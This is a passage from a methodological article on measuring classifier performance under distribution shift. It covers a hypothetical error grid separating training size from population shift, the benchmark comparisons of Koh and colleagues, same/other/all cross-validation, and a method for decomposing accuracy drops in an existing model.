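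Ranking methods by training them on a small share of the data also assumes that whichever method does better with little data will do better with plenty. The line isn't evidence for this, because it relates two test results for the same trained model. Learning curves can cross or meet. They nearly did on the DNA splice sites, where Rainforth and Wood's forest did clearly worse than a random forest after training on a tenth of the data but tied with it after full training.

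### Where the relation breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found shifts without a reliable line, including the one between hospitals in tissue images. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The range stayed wide when they averaged each model over ten training runs. For a medical classifier, this counterexample may be more relevant than the many successes with everyday photographs.

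Models pretrained on other images sometimes followed the usual line and sometimes a different one. A line fitted to filters trained from scratch may therefore not apply to a filter built on a large language model.

Shortcuts and wrong labels cause further exceptions. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the line bends into a moon shape when the training data contain a misleading correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate on shifted data. Chest X-ray archives can easily have both problems, since the software that extracts labels from reports makes mistakes and a network can recognise the hospital from the film.

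Work from 2025 and 2026 adds more exceptions, several of them important for safety. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studies datasets assembled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes after training. For the worst-served group, it found no strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, though it compared only five training runs with different random seeds, which is few for measuring a correlation. The size of the shift did predict accuracy on shifted data well.

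Average accuracy can be the wrong measure to compare. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that shifts often come with class imbalance, and that accuracy may not be sensitive enough to it, so the paper also compares F1 scores averaged over the classes. It also warns that models trained on poorly curated text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) can give a spurious prediction of performance under shift.

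The relation is weaker still for monitors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 methods of detecting out-of-distribution inputs across many image classifiers. The correlation between a classifier's accuracy on familiar images and its success in detecting unfamiliar ones was only 0.04. The correlation with calibration error was slightly stronger, at −0.17, but the paper calls even that a misleading artefact of pooling different kinds of models. So an evaluator who picks the most accurate classifier in a small-training split has no reason to expect it to be the best at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

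The results on choosing between models are also mixed. Koh and colleagues found that models chosen by their score on shifted validation data did at least as well on shifted data as models chosen by their score on familiar data, but they cite an earlier study of a different benchmark that found the opposite. In chemistry, *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes results on 60 cancer datasets in which choosing models by a popular split, which holds out whole molecular frameworks, could lead to poor choices for later discoveries. That split is designed to hold out unfamiliar molecules, so a random split deserves at least as much caution.

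### A grid of training size and population

An evaluator can separate the effect of scarce data from the effect of a shift from $P$ to $Q$ by training the same method on a large and a small set of records from $P$ and testing both classifiers on $P$ and on $Q$. The error rates in this grid are hypothetical.

| | Tested on the familiar population $P$ | Tested on the shifted population $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
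| Large training set | 2% | 12% |
| Small training set | 9% | 21% |

On familiar data, scarcity raises the error rate by 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points. With a large training set, the shift raises it by 12 − 2 = 10 points. If these increases added up, the small-data classifier would have an error rate of 2 + 7 + 10 = 19% on $Q$. Its actual error rate is 21%, and the extra 2 points are the interaction, meaning that scarcity raises the error rate more when there is also a shift. The scarcity term in the equation above is 21 − 12 = 9 points here, because it compares the two classifiers on $Q$ and so includes the interaction.

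A small-training split supplies only the figures in the first column. The evaluator would learn that a shortage of data raises the error rate by 7 points, from 2% to 9%, but those two rates would be the same whether a shift added 30 points or none.

Whether scarcity has a larger effect after the shift depends on the scale. Scarcity adds more percentage points to the error rate on shifted data (9, against 7 on familiar data), but the relative increase is smaller (a factor of 1.75, against 4.5). Reporting all four error rates lets readers make either comparison.

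Interactions are also hard to measure. With 1,000 independent test cases for each cell, the standard errors would be about 1.0 point for scarcity, 1.1 for the shift and 1.9 for the interaction. The estimates of 7 and 10 points would be much larger than their standard errors, but an interaction of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Testing the two classifiers on the same cases usually improves precision, but random variation in which examples are drawn for the small training set reduces it, so the evaluator should repeat the small-data row with several draws of that set.

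A grid can have more than two sizes and two populations. The artificial experiment by Detavernier and De Bock has three of each. A grid can also vary the number of training records of one type. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), the training set has $n$ images, of which $N$ come from an under-represented type. Changing $N$ alters the severity of what the paper calls "low-data drift", and setting $N$ to zero produces "unseen data shift". A separate experiment varies $n$ while keeping the ratio $N/n$ fixed.

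A small-training split corresponds to the fixed-ratio experiment. If 100 of 10,000 records belong to a rare type, a random tenth has about ten of them among 1,000 records, so the type is still about 1% of the training data. Low-data drift, by contrast, changes the proportions. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), which uses the same categories, the types are unevenly distributed in training and evenly distributed in testing. Low-data drift is therefore a distribution shift, despite its name, and would exist in a training set of any size.

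### Choosing what to compare the shifted result with

Even the 10-point drop under shift in the grid can have two causes. The classifier may do badly on $Q$ because it trained on $P$, or the cases in $Q$ may be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. If farmers in the test region plant wheat more densely, the heads are harder to pick out even for a program that trained on that region.

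To separate the causes, let $g$ be a classifier trained on as many records as $f$, but from $Q$. Then

$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = [R_Q(f) - R_Q(g)] + [R_Q(g) - R_P(f)].$$

Suppose that in the hypothetical grid, a classifier trained at the new hospital on the same number of films has an error rate of 5% there. Then 12 − 5 = 7 of the 10 points come from training at a different hospital, and 5 − 2 = 3 points come from harder cases.

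Training $g$ takes a lot of labelled data from $Q$, which is usually what the evaluator lacks. Koh and colleagues could not do it for any of their ten datasets, because most of the data was in the original training sets. They used four substitutes:

- For a mixed comparison, they replaced part of the training set with records from $Q$, kept the total size about the same, and tested on other records from $Q$. This keeps the test population fixed, though it may understate how well a classifier trained only on $Q$ would do.
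- For a comparison at home, they tested the original classifier on new records from $P$. This needs no extra training but ignores differences in difficulty. It works best when there are many sources and chance decides which are for training, as with the 323 wildlife cameras in one dataset.
- Where the concern was a neglected group, they compared accuracy on the worst-served group with the average.
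- For one dataset, they shuffled all the records and made a random split with a training set of the original size.

Keeping the training size constant matters in the mixed comparison and the random split because a larger training set could otherwise account for part of the gap. The table gives results for five of the datasets.

| Task and shift | Familiar comparison | Familiar score | Shifted score |
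|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | At home | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Toxic online comments, worst-served group | Average | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Land use in satellite images, later years, worst region | Mixed | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Genetic changes in cell images, new laboratory batches | Mixed | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Activity of molecules, new molecular frameworks | Random split | 34.4% | 27.2% |

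The scores are accuracies except in the last row, which gives average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks active molecules above inactive ones. The mixed comparisons are the most convincing evidence of a harmful shift, because the classifier did much better on the shifted population after training on some data from it. Koh and colleagues chose these datasets for their large drops in performance, so the gaps don't show how harmful shifts usually are. They left out others in which a real shift did little damage, including one on recognising objects from a car in different places.

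### Training sets of equal size

Cross-validation can compare training on one source with training on another. Hocking, Thibault and colleagues (2024), in *SOAK*, call their version "same/other/all" cross-validation. Suppose there are films from hospitals A and B, and the evaluator divides each hospital's films into ten folds. To test on the films in fold 3 of hospital B, the evaluator trains three classifiers:

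- "Same" trains on hospital B's films from the other nine folds.
- "Other" trains on hospital A's films from those nine folds.
- "All" trains on both.

The evaluator repeats this for every fold and both hospitals, which takes 60 training runs, and compares the errors with paired t-tests. If "other" does about as well as "same", hospital A's films are adequate training data for hospital B. If "all" does better than "same", combining the hospitals helps.

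The published method uses every available record without equalising the sizes of the training sets, so a difference between "same" and "other" can come from size, shift or both. STL10 is a set of photographs whose two official parts have 8,000 and 5,000 images. The error with "other" was 1.4 points higher than with "same" for one part and 1.1 points lower for the other part. Hocking and colleagues attribute this reversal to sample size and treat the two parts as similar. The "all" classifier always has the most data, so its advantage over "same" may also come from size.

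In some cases, though, the amount of training data cannot explain the result. One dataset of handwritten Japanese characters has official parts of 60,000 and 10,000 images. The "other" classifier's error was at least 4.1 points higher on both parts, even when it had six times as much training data as "same". The two parts must therefore differ in some way that affects the classifier. The researchers also used sonar to look for places in four rivers where sturgeon could spawn. The rivers had similar amounts of data, so "other" trained on about three times as much as "same". Its error was still higher on every river, by 0.5 to 4.6 points.

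Half of the 20 datasets had clearly different subsets by this method. Most of those had data from different places or combined different sets of images. In nine of the 11 datasets with official training and test parts, the two parts were similar. All these results come from one linear model, and a more flexible classifier might cope better or worse with the same differences.

The software that accompanies the method can equalise the sizes of the training sets. According to the manual page *ResamplingSameOtherSizesCV*, the default setting uses all the records, and another setting also trains on random subsets cut down to the sizes of the "same" and "other" sets. *Newer resamplers*, a guide to the software, demonstrates this on 600 artificial records from one population, a quarter labelled A and the rest B. The training sets of different sizes gave clearly different errors, although A and B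 differed only in size. Someone who ran only the default comparison could have mistaken this for a difference between the groups.

Equalising cuts every training set to the size of the smallest, so it measures how much shift worsens performance when data are scarce. In the hypothetical grid, that drop is 21 − 9 = 12 points, compared with 10 points for large training sets. An evaluator who plans to use a large training set should therefore repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the drop shrinks as the training set grows.

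### Analysing a classifier that already exists

Evaluators cannot always retrain a classifier, for example when another company built it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a method that needs only the finished classifier and labelled test records from $P$ and $Q$. It fits a second classifier to tell the two populations apart, then uses that classifier's output to give more weight to inputs that are common in both. Comparing the classifier's error on this shared population with its error on $P$ and $Q$ divides the total drop into three parts:

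- $Q$ may contain more of the cases that were already difficult in $P$.
- The same input may call for a different label in $Q$.
- $Q$ may contain inputs that were rare or absent in $P$ and that the classifier gets wrong.

One of their examples is a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained on people in West Virginia, it was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. If accuracy dropped because Maryland has a larger share of people whose employment is hard to predict, developers could give such people more weight in the West Virginia training data. If it dropped because the relation between people's characteristics and employment is different in Maryland, developers might need new labels from Maryland or additional features.

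The method does not vary the size of the training set, so it cannot show whether more records from West Virginia would have helped. In a small-training split, $P$ and $Q$ are identical, so the shared population is also the same, and all three parts would be zero apart from chance, even if the classifier were wrong half the time.
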